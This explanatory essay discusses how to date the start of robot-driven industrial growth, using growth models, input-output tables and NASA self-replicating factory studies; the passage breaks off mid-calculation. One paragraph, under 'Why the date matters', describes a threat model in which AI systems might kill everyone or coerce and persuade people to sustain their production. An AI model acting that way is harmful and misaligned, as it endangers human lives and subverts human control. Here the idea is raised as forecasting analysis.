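# How to tell when robot-driven industrial growth has begun

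## What is supposed to start, and what could count as the start

Industry grows when people use part of its output to build more factories, machines and power plants. So far, that growth has needed workers as well as equipment. A country that doubled its machine tools without adding workers to run them would get far less than double the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's stock of machines has never grown explosively because human labour complements machines and eventually runs short. Some researchers expect AI and robots to remove that limit. If AI systems could do the thinking that industrial work requires and robots could do the physical work, machines could mine the ore, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory.

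Robot-driven industrial growth is growth of industrial capacity in which machines do most of the work of building new machines and factories. The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that such growth, once begun, would become far faster than any industrial growth on record. Robots could come to build most new robots in an economy that still grew by only 3 per cent a year, so proof that robot-driven growth had begun would not show that an explosion was under way.

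### The hypothesis and its three stages

Davidson and Hadshar set out the hypothesis in *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), written for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they have low confidence in its methods. They start from AI that can do human cognitive work and expect physical work to follow later, because it is more varied and data about it costs more to collect. They then describe three stages.

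In the stage Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI can follow their movements, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage first because it doesn't require better robots. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold: roughly a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

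Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Robots and other machines gradually take over the physical work, and people keep the tasks at which they have a strong comparative advantage until no such tasks remain. A whole set of factories reproduces, rather than any single robot copying itself. Some machines in these factories make parts for the machines that make parts for robots. The robots then build more factories, which build more robots.

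The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a very wide range of structures. Small things take less time to build than large ones, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals, so Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to keep shrinking the machines.

On the definition given above, robot-driven growth would begin during the shift from AI-directed human labour to autonomous factories, when machines start doing most of the work of making machines. Davidson and Hadshar also use the word "explosion" for the human-labour stage, although they write that an explosion requires the feedback loop that only self-replicating robots create. The difference matters for interpreting the statistics, because factory output could rise tenfold, far more than in an ordinary boom, while people still did most of the work.

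The transition would have no clear starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be gradual, because people must help build the first capable robots. They would call the industrial explosion "underway" once robots are "integrated deeply enough to begin self-sustaining growth", but they give no numerical threshold for that integration.

### Stocks, flows and doubling times

People often mix up two measures of robot numbers. Installations are a flow, the number of robots newly put to work in a year. The operational stock is the estimated number in use at the end of a year. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots, installs 200 and scraps 80. Its stock ends the year at 1,120, a rise of 12 per cent. If it installs 180 the next year and again scraps 80, installations fall by 10 per cent but the stock grows to 1,220, so reports of a slump in installations and a record stock could both be true.

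The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its present growth rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year (0.12 for 12 per cent) is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
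| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 12% | 6.1 years | 3.1 |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3 |
| 41% | 2 years | 31 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% | 6 months | about 1 million |

According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's robots last doubled in six years, or about 12 per cent growth a year. They guess that robots able to replicate would at first double in roughly a year, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arrived at a similar figure for the output of a fully automated economy. A doubling time calculated "at its present growth rate" is somewhat unreliable, because one boom year in which growth jumps from 12 to 25 per cent cuts it in half, and the next year may restore it.

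### Level, rate and structure

Robot-driven industrial growth would begin gradually, so dating its onset requires a stated threshold. Three kinds of threshold could mark the start.

A level threshold is a size that some quantity has to reach. One candidate is a high task share, meaning that machines perform a large fraction of manufacturing work, measured by time, cost or number of tasks. The start might be the year that fraction passes one half. Another candidate is a large output from lights-out factories, which run some or all of their shifts with no production workers present.

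With a rate threshold, the start is when growth reaches a set speed. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the explosion by the doubling time of robots once automation is well advanced, so a rule might place the start at the first time the number of robots doubles in under two years. A rule could instead use fast growth of physical capital (the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure that production uses), which would include the many machines that nobody counts as robots. It could also use output. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval (growth of 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

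A structural threshold is based on closure, the share of the parts, materials and labour a production system needs that it can supply itself. The candidate for the start is a closed production loop, where that share reaches 100 per cent. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at the research organisation METR, proposed a milestone of this kind, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, and it is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

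In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones on the way to that point and beyond it, based on how much a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector today, it would fall by 100 per cent. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can first produce anything, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

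Tests of rate, level and structure can give different results for the same economy. In an imaginary economy, factories need a fixed amount of work, robots do one hour of it in every thousand, and the number of robots doubles each year. The economy immediately passes a test of rate that requires doubling within two years, but it fails any serious test of level, which measures the share of tasks robots do. After nine years there are 512 times as many robots and they do just over half of the work, so the economy now passes a test of level set at one half. But if people still assemble every gearbox by hand, and robot production would stop without them, the economy fails the test of structure just as it did at the start. If the number of robots then levels off, the economy will also fail the test of rate, even though robots do more of the work than ever.

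In Binder's model of the build-out, too, the autonomous sector grows very fast from almost nothing after AI able to do human work arrives, while total output still takes several years to double. The onset would come years earlier if it were defined by a threshold on robots rather than by the same threshold on total output.

Cotra's post gives a reason not to read too much into a high task share. She reckons that farm yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machinery, and by 100 per cent without people, because people and machines need each other. But if we required full closure, we could miss the start of robot-driven growth. Binder points out that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the workers whom machines had displaced could move to the remaining task. That would be robot-driven growth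 even though the loop was still open. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that the remaining tasks would be so easy to staff. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra agree that people are still essential today, and he stresses that the leftover jobs are scattered, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of its work needs that person in Chile.

### Early signs, false alarms and late detection

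A leading indicator changes before the event it is used to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Component supply and factory construction are leading indicators, and Denain and Rivière (2026) use them in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* to estimate how quickly robot output could rise. Early signs are easy to misread, however, because a firm can order motors and gearboxes for robots that nobody ends up buying.

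Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab prefer to wait for economic effects. Their *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve economic measures and favours direct ones over leading ones, which they consider more speculative. For each measure, they simulate a range of values from that measure's behaviour up to 2019, and they label a reading "strong evidence" of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile of that range. In July 2026, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private business assets were the only two measures with that label. Growth in output and productivity looked ordinary, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

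A rule that dated the onset from a "strong" reading on capital's share would therefore have produced a false alarm, in which an indicator crosses its threshold although robot-driven industrial growth has not begun. Both series had been drifting upward for years, and the lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence. Chance can also cause false alarms. If twelve unrelated measures each had a one-in-twenty probability of a "strong" reading in an ordinary year, at least one would show it in 46 per cent of such years. The real measures are related, so the figure is only a guide. The lab's measure of structure gave no such signal. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a good that goes to capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain, and the lab equates 100 per cent with a full self-replication loop. For electronics, the share was flat or falling slightly.

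The drawback of waiting for certainty is the detection delay, the time between the onset and the moment when the data can show it. Part of the delay comes from collecting and publishing the data. The detailed US tables of what each industry buys from every other industry rest on a survey that the Census Bureau runs every five years, and Binder notes that in August 2026 the latest set still described 2017. In the same span of nine years, the imaginary economy went from one hour in a thousand to more than half.

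The rest of the delay would remain even if statistics were instant. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, people do odd tasks, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. She also thinks AI researchers would hardly notice when machines first became adequate at their work, because nobody hands a job to a machine that can barely do it. A factory owner who can still hire people has just as little reason to give the work to a barely adequate robot.

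Cotra and Lee disagree on whether current humanoid robots count, so they also disagree on whether a trend in humanoids has started. Lee treats humanoids as the main sign and would track their number, cost and ease of repair. If other robots improved quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would accept any machine that takes over more of the production chain as evidence. She could therefore see a surge in robots bolted to factory floors as an early sign of robot-driven growth, even if Lee considered it a false alarm.

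### Why the date matters

People who want to date the onset are mostly concerned about power. Davidson and Hadshar argue that in a fast explosion, the country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a government whose statistics ran two years late could learn that a rival's growth had begun only when the rival was already four times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that authoritarian states might grow faster, because they can save and reinvest more or ignore environmental rules. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. Binder also worries about domestic politics, since a government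 that needs neither workers' taxes nor soldiers has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Thresholds of level and rate work for these purposes, which concern physical output. Cotra worries instead that AI systems might kill everyone, and she needs a threshold of structure because systems that still depended on people would destroy themselves by doing that. Short of full closure, she wants to know how many people the machines still need. If they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, AI systems might be able to coerce or persuade enough people to help. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions, and she would like somebody to map the production chain and track the number as it shrinks.

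## Growth theory: when machines can replace the labour that limits growth

Economists use a simple model of production to explain why industry needs workers. Adding robots to that model shows what would have to change before growth no longer depended on workers. According to *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, labour is probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy.

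### A model with workers and robots

Write a country's yearly output as

Y = A·K^α·(L + bR)^(1−α)

Here K is the value of ordinary machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, R is the number of robots, and A is the level of technology. One robot does the work of b workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output depends on K rather than labour.

An invented economy has 1,000 workers, no robots, $300 million of machines and an output of $100 million a year, and α is one third. If the owners double the machines and keep the same workers, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. They need eight times as many machines to double output. Economists call this diminishing returns.

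Capital grows by what people invest, less what wears out, so its growth rate is s·(Y/K) − δ, where s is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose s is 20 per cent, δ is 5 per cent, and each dollar of capital initially yields 33 cents of output a year. Capital at first grows by 1.7 per cent a year. As capital accumulates, each dollar of it yields less output, and growth stops when the yield falls to 25 cents. Output is then only 15 per cent higher than at the start. Real economies keep growing because technology improves and workforces expand, which the example leaves out.

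Now let firms buy robots at a price p. A few robots change little, because bR is small beside L. But the economy can build robots, and once they do far more work than people, output is close to A·K^α·(bR)^(1−α). Doubling the machines and the robots together now doubles output. The yield on each dollar of capital, robots included, settles at a constant, c. If firms split their spending in the most productive way, a third of it goes to ordinary machines and two thirds to robots, and

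c = A·α^α·[(1−α)·b/p]^(1−α)

Capital then grows at a steady rate of s·c − δ. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by that rate. The table applies these formulas to the invented economy.

| Cost of robots to replace one worker | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Doubling time, 20% saved | Doubling time, 50% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.23 | growth stops | 11 years |
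| $100,000 | $0.37 | 30 years | 5 years |
| $50,000 | $0.58 | 10 years | 3 years |
| $25,000 | $0.92 | 5 years | 1.7 years |

Growth could therefore stay quite ordinary even with robots that can do everything a worker does, if the robots are expensive or if people consume most of what the economy makes.

Robots can also spread without producing lasting growth. In this economy, a firm gains more from a robot than from another ordinary machine once replacing a worker costs less than $600,000. But at a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth lasts only if the cost is below about $180,000. Between those two costs, robots spread for a while and then growth stops. At $400,000, robots eventually do 37 per cent of the work and output levels off 40 per cent above its starting point. At $200,000, they eventually do 89 per cent of the work and output levels off at six times its starting point. The economy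 would then have passed a threshold set at half of all work, even though its growth does not last.

### Signs that follow from the model

If robots had begun to lift the limit that labour places on growth, returns on capital would stop falling as capital per worker rose. Without robots, an eightfold rise in machines per worker cuts the yearly return on an extra dollar of machines from 11 cents to under 3. With robots, the return stays at c however much capital the economy adds. Flat returns alone are weak evidence, because better technology also keeps returns from falling. They would be stronger evidence if capital per worker were rising much faster than technology could explain.

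A sharper test uses the payback time of a robot, which is the time it takes to earn back its cost. To sustain growth, a robot must pay for itself before it wears out, with time to spare because people consume part of what robots earn. Rearranging s·c > δ gives 1/c < s/δ, which means the payback time on the whole package of robots and machines must be shorter than the saving rate times the life of the equipment. If equipment lasts 20 years and people save a fifth of output, the payback time must be under four years.

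The last sign is a rise in capital's share of income. In the model, this share equals α plus (1−α) times the fraction of work that robots do. It would rise from 33 to 40 per cent when robots did a tenth of the work, and to 67 per cent when they did half. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and likewise find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share, even if machines did no research. That would break the "Kaldor facts", regularities in long-run growth that include roughly stable shares for labour and capital. In real data, capital's share also moves for reasons unrelated to robots, such as changes in profit margins.

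### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first doubling would take about a year. They reach this figure in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run the machines.

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on comparing a factory's capital with the value it adds each year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could replace itself in a year, and one that makes half as much would need two. They apply this to US manufacturing in 2022, using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles the national accounts. Dividing physical capital of $5.4 trillion by annual value added of $2.6 trillion gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. They print both amounts as billions, but they must be trillions. The whole US private sector holds about $27 trillion of plant and equipment,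 according to Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which draws on the same agency's tables, so $5.4 trillion is a plausible fifth of the total. Davidson and Hadshar's summary table also has the formula upside down, although their worked example is right.

That figure applies only if new machines stand idle until a full copy of the old stock is ready. If each machine starts work immediately, capital grows continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 48 per cent a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. Neither figure includes wear or the cost of labour. If 8 per cent of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. If half of the value added also pays for labour by people or robots, it rises to 4.3 years.

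Davidson and Hadshar estimate that labour is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They expect round-the-clock running to outweigh this cost, and they think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their estimated doubling time of a year or less depends on those judgements, since the official figures alone give a longer one. The calculation also treats everything factories make as new capital, although much of it is food, medicine and other consumer goods. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a note that only a small part of today's capital makes more capital.

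Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and they double that for skilled AI control, so the robot's work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen their estimate of the doubling time. The price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, factories would have to double too, and the price of the robots would have to cover the building costs almost at once. Very fast construction also costs more. These extra costs become small at a doubling time of around two years, so they settle on one to two years, then reduce this to about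 a year because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making robots.

A payback time calculated from today's wage also understates how long the investment will take to pay for itself once robots are common. As robots multiply, each one's work becomes less valuable, and they need other machines to work with. In the invented economy, a $100,000 robot that does six people's work pays for itself in three months at the starting wage. Once robots do most of the work, the robots and their machines together take ten months. Payback at current wages would therefore be a useful early sign that firms will buy robots, but a poor guide to how fast the economy will grow.

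Davidson and Hadshar are not quite consistent about their result. They give a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text, but they end the appendix with "a few years" and point out there that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

With fixed technology, growth would be fast but the doubling time would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shorten because goods usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. Based on studies of other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They take the lower limit on the doubling time from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

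### From one sector to a whole economy

US factories depend on mines, power stations and builders, which need capital of their own. *The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with this by using tables of what each of 398 US industries buys from the others. The output of every good has to cover its use as an input, the replacement of worn-out equipment and the building of new equipment. In symbols,

x = Mx + Dx + gBx

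where x lists the output of each industry, M holds the inputs that each dollar of output requires, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital itself. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest growth rate g that such an economy can sustain, together with the mix of industries that achieves it. In this calculation people consume nothing, so Binder works out the effect of consumption separately. The table shows how the maximum rate falls as he adds one allowance after another.

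| Allowances, added one by one | Growth a year (doubling time), plants run as now | Growth a year (doubling time), plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% (1.1 years) | 85% (0.8 years) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 56% (1.2 years) | 79% (0.9 years) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 51% (1.4 years) | 70% (1.0 years) |
| Time to build and deliver | 45% (1.5 years) | 59% (1.2 years) |
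| Some output consumed | 23% (3.0 years) | 32% (2.2 years) |

Consumption makes the biggest difference, as in the simple model. The cost of robots matters more than Binder sometimes allows. In his own series, if plants run as they do now, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 56 to 33 per cent a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Yet in his August 2026 article, he writes that such a rise would not affect the growth rate significantly.

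The mix of industries would also change, which statisticians could observe. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent in the United States today, and construction makes up 20 per cent, compared with 5. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the order in which these changes would come. If today's economy were fully automated, machinery and primary metals would double within months. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest of the important sectors. If half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to come into use, utilities would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

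A statistician watching machinery orders might therefore see the start years before one watching electricity. But an ordinary investment boom also raises machinery output, so the earlier sign is more likely to give a false alarm. The sequence would also be less clear in a real economy, because Binder's calculation assumes that a planner who knows the best path chooses every investment.

In a simpler calculation in the same part, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of national output into a small, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 per cent, roughly the share the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years. For most of those twelve years, the automated sector would be too small to show in the national growth figures.

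All these figures assume that industry keeps its present methods. Binder drops that assumption in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds doubling times of four to eight months. An automated firm needs no staff offices, and it could choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner or return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast as today's economy could, because industry has since replaced workers with ever more equipment.

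Delays in bringing new capital into use limit how much growth speeds up when methods improve. If new capital takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ), where a is the yearly output of a unit of capital. If the delay is one year and capital produces its own value in a year, growth is 57 per cent a year. Doubling the output of each unit of capital raises growth only to 85 per cent.

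One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, would hold back growth. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the required capital for that, but said he had not looked into it in detail. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day, and a third answered that arms races have no natural limit. Even on this answer, fast growth would need buyers, such as governments, that want factories and weapons for their own sake.

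Binder says that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since every rate in the series assumes that machines can do all the work.

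### Tasks that stay human

The main objection to the simple model is that it assumes robots can replace workers in every task. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks can hold back the rest of production. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have made this argument about AI. It extends William Baumol's observation that services such as teaching become relatively expensive when their productivity lags behind that of manufacturing.

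The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements, as car bodies and wheels are. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the tasks. Total effective labour is then

T = [f·m^ρ + (1−f)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where m is the amount of work machines put into each of their tasks and h the amount people put into each of theirs. Both equal 1 at the start. Let σ be one half, so that ρ is −1, and let machines do half of the tasks. If they do a hundred times as much work on each, T rises only from 1 to 1.98. However many robots the economy adds, T never exceeds 2 unless people do more on the tasks that remain.

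They could do more if displaced workers moved to those tasks. The table shows the ceiling on T when machine labour is unlimited, with and without such moves. Tasks can partly substitute for one another in the columns for σ = 0.61, but not at all with fixed proportions.

| Tasks machines do | σ = 0.61, workers stay put | σ = 0.61, workers move | Fixed proportions, workers stay put | Fixed proportions, workers move |
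|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 35 | 350 | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 20 |

Binder's reply, 20-fold growth when one task in 20 needs a human, is the bottom right-hand figure. It assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that workers can move freely. Lee's mine in Chile needs a worker on site, so it belongs in the columns where workers stay put. With fixed proportions, that one immobile worker would cancel the whole gain.

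Binder also argues that the tasks people usually name as hard to automate hardly matter here, because a self-reproducing economy does not need waiters, teachers or lawyers. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he sorts the tasks it does need and finds that a third of them require movement and skilled hands. About half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit the machines. Maintenance and repair make up 18 per cent, and Binder considers them particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped spaces. His reply narrows the bottleneck to a few trades that every factory needs.

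The value of 0.61 in the table comes from *GATE* (2025), a model that Epoch AI built to trace how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. Its production function replaces L + bR in the simple one with a composite of tasks like T, and adds a factor, such as land or minerals, whose supply cannot grow. This fixed factor brings back diminishing returns even after full automation. If its exponent is 0.1, output per unit of capital halves when capital grows a thousandfold.

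Growth in the GATE model speeds up well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it can do 50 to 70 per cent. They also ran a more pessimistic version, in which investors are unsure how far automation will go, AI developers capture less of the value of their research, and workers cannot change tasks. When AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, growth in this version still reaches 12 per cent a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

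These percentages are poor thresholds for factories. *GATE* does not distinguish manual from mental tasks, and its builders note that AI has made slower progress in the physical world. It also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, which may be long before any firm uses AI to do so. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than anyone had planned. However, GATE leaves out any effect of AI on other technology, which would make growth faster.

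The result also depends on a value of σ that nobody has measured under anything like these conditions, and that GATE holds constant however far automation goes. Even so, the table matters for dating the onset. If machines could do half of all tasks, σ were 0.61 and workers moved freely, output could rise to nearly six times its starting level before the remaining human tasks stopped further growth. At 20 per cent a year, that would take almost ten years. Until then, the growth figures would look the same as those of an economy whose machines could do everything, and the only way to distinguish the two would be to count the tasks that still needed people.

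## Engineering studies: how much of itself a production system can build

Engineers who design self-reproducing machines have to list everything such a machine would still need from outside. Their methods can also be used to count the work that still needs people. The field began with John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He also devised the growth calculation that Binder uses.

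*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's thought experiment. A machine with an arm sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts until it has built a second machine, then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

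Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine floats in a sea of finished parts, so it only has to sort and join them. He saw that such assumptions could make the problem trivial. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise complete copy of itself would "reproduce" easily. A claim that machines build machines therefore means little until we know what they start from. Starting from finished parts is easiest, starting from metal bars and sheets is harder, and starting from rock is hardest. Even a plant where robots build robots, such as FANUC's in Japan, may start from finished parts.

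### Four ways to measure closure

Analysts can measure closure by mass, number of part types, value or labour. The results can differ widely, for example when a factory builds a robot but buys the chips, sensors and precision bearings.

| Measure | Whole robot | Supplied by the factory's own machines | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 100 kg | 96 kg | 96% |
| Part types | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Value | $50,000 | $30,000 | 60% |
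| Labour | 400 hours of work | 100 hours | 25% |

Space engineers usually measure closure by mass, because launch costs depend on weight. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a "Tukey ratio", which divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of all inputs and equals zero for a fully self-replicating system. Measuring by mass makes a system look more self-sufficient than it is if it imports light parts that are hard to make. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs but cannot produce. Several studies from around 1980 estimated that factories in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure if they imported items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

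The world's industry already makes all its own parts and materials, so its closure is 100 per cent by mass, part types and value, and only the labour measure can still rise. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, treat this as proof that closure is possible, since the factories of the United States must have come from other factories. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which a century ago turned ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars. People ran all of these factories, but Freitas and Merkle still call such an economy self-replicating, a definition that would put the start of robot-driven growth before robots existed.

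### A factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at a ten-week NASA study in California designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. The "seed" would weigh 100 tons and expand into a disc 120 metres across in one working year, which the team counted as two calendar years in its growth table. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for the floor. Mining robots would dig more soil from a pit around the edge, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

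Earlier studies had accepted partial closure. Freitas and Merkle report that this team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, but not in information, because operators on Earth could control the factory remotely.

The team assumed that a 100-ton seed could copy itself in one working year. It chose that mass partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much. It then added up the equipment needed to make 100 tons of machinery per working year and got 63 to 146 tons, which implies a copying time of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 working years. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. Even a copying time of two calendar years would be within the range of doubling times that Binder and Davidson and Hadshar give for a whole economy, but the study does little to confirm that range because the team assumed the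 copying time.

If each unit worked alone on its own copy, the number of units would double every working year, reaching 512 after ten working years, or 20 calendar years after the landing. If all the machines worked together on each new unit, new equipment would start work sooner. There would then be about 12,400 units after the same period, with a total output of 1.2 million tons per working year. The number would grow 2.7-fold each working year instead of twofold because growth would compound continuously rather than yearly.

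To test whether lunar soil could supply the factory, the team calculated an extraction ratio for each chemical element,

R = O / (E·I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team put at 93 per cent. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains. A factory that was one tenth aluminium would have to process 1.6 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a factory that was just one thousandth copper would have to process 75 kg. The scarcest element, relative to need, sets the amount for the whole factory.

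| Make-up of the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed per kg of factory |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its mass from 2 to 14 kg of soil. The last tenth takes ten to a thousand times as much digging. Freitas and Zachary (1981) conclude that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent on the Moon and import the rest.

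These figures cover only chemical elements. A factory might extract all the iron and chromium for a ball bearing and still be unable to grind the balls accurately enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, sets a stricter standard that also requires the factory to make every tool it uses to make its parts.

Tools also lengthen the parts list, because each machine added to make a missing part contains parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with P types of part, and making each type requires, on average, r types that are new to the factory. The full list then contains P(1 + r + r² + …) types, which equals P/(1−r) if r is below one. With P at 1,000, the list grows to 2,000 types if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is one or more, the list never ends. Human industry shows that a finite list exists, but Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows how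 small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### Why the last few per cent matter

The same sum gives the value of partial closure. If a system makes a fraction c of its own inputs, each unit of new equipment needs 1−c units of input from outside, so one unit from outside supports 1/(1−c) units of equipment. With c at 95 per cent, this formula gives Binder's 20-fold growth when people do one task in 20.

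| Made inside the system | Equipment per unit of outside input | Doublings that a fixed outside supply allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 |

The last column starts from a system that gets everything from outside. Raising closure from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the possible output by five, and raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies it by ten. If equipment doubled every year, a system that reached 90 per cent closure and stayed there would use up its fixed outside supply in little more than three years. To keep growing, it would have to halve the share it gets from outside every time its equipment doubled.

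The last few per cent are also likely to be the hardest to make. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, a writer on space manufacturing, who pointed out that 96 per cent closure would cut the material sent to the Moon 25-fold. Friedman added that chips are a poor choice for a small system to make, because making a few ounces of them requires many tons of equipment. In the NASA design, chip-making took up 7 of the 100 tons.

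This matters less for a whole economy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons and turning out one chip a minute would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days. A large industry could spread the cost of such a machine over many robots, while a 100-ton seed could not.

### The human hours in a robot

On Earth, the outside input is human labour, and an input-output table shows how much of it goes into a product. The table of purchases in *The AI Industrial Explosion* can be combined with the hours that people work in each industry. In symbols,

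v = h + vM, so v = h(I − M)⁻¹

where h lists the hours worked in each industry per dollar of its output, M is the table of inputs as before, and I is the identity matrix. The result, v, lists all the human hours behind a dollar of each product, including those of suppliers and their suppliers. The term (I − M)⁻¹ is the matrix version of 1/(1−c). Adding the replacement of worn-out equipment to M brings in the hours that went into the machines themselves.

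Suppose a robot takes people 100 hours to assemble and contains $20,000 of components and $10,000 of metal. Each $1,000 of components takes 6 hours of work, $100 of other components and $300 of metal. Each $1,000 of metal takes 2 hours of work, from the mine onwards, and $250 of components such as drill parts. If p and q are the total hours behind $1,000 of components and of metal,

p = 6 + 0.1p + 0.3q
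q = 2 + 0.25p

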